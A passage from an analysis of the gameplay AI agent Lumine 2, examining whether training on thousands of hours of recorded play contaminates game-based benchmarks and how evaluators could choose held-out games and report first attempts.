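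A developer of a large model could copy parts of this method, such as writing actions in a compact format and reasoning only when needed, but a model many times larger would still take longer to process each frame. It is also unclear how much general reasoning ability a model keeps after imitating thousands of hours of gameplay. Lumine's training included web data to protect that ability, but game results can't measure how well this worked.

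The games in *Gym-Anything-RT* demand quick reactions to situations that no recording covers. Running Lumine 2 on them in real time would show whether its quickness is a general skill or whether its speed in *Cyberpunk 2077* depends largely on having seen people play that game or similar ones.

### Practice as contamination

Training on recorded play weakens the claim that these tests resist contamination. From many recordings of the same mission, Lumine 2 can learn where players turn, which enemies they avoid and which button they click next. It can then adapt to small differences as they arise, whereas a stored sequence of keys would fail at some point in 24 hours of fights and traffic. Divided evenly, 10,000 hours of recordings across 134 games is about 75 hours per game, enough to cover the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* almost three times.

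Whether training on recordings of a game contaminates a test on that game depends on the test's purpose. The training is useful if the goal is an agent that can play *Cyberpunk 2077*, perhaps to check it for bugs. But if the test is meant to measure how an agent copes with the unfamiliar, evaluators can't interpret the score without knowing what was in the recordings.

Lumine 2's developers have released the model and 8,788 hours of its training data, so outsiders can look up many of the games and missions it was trained on. At least 1,200 hours are missing, however, so the released data alone can't rule out training on a particular game. Companies that sell general-purpose models rarely publish anything comparable.

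The same openness makes these games less useful for testing later models. Any developer can now add the recordings to a general-purpose model's training data, and NitroGen's method works on public videos that show the controller. A model could then have been trained on gameplay even though its developers never meant to train it on games, and a quiz about a game's plot would not reveal this.

Researchers who want to test how agents play unfamiliar games therefore need to exclude whole games from training, along with their sequels and close imitations, and to choose test games released after both the gameplay recordings and the base model's text were collected. They should also separately report the agent's first attempt, made before any practice or fine-tuning. *Phantom Blade Zero* could be such a test for Lumine 2, but perhaps not for Lumine 2's successor if that model is trained on recordings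 of the game.
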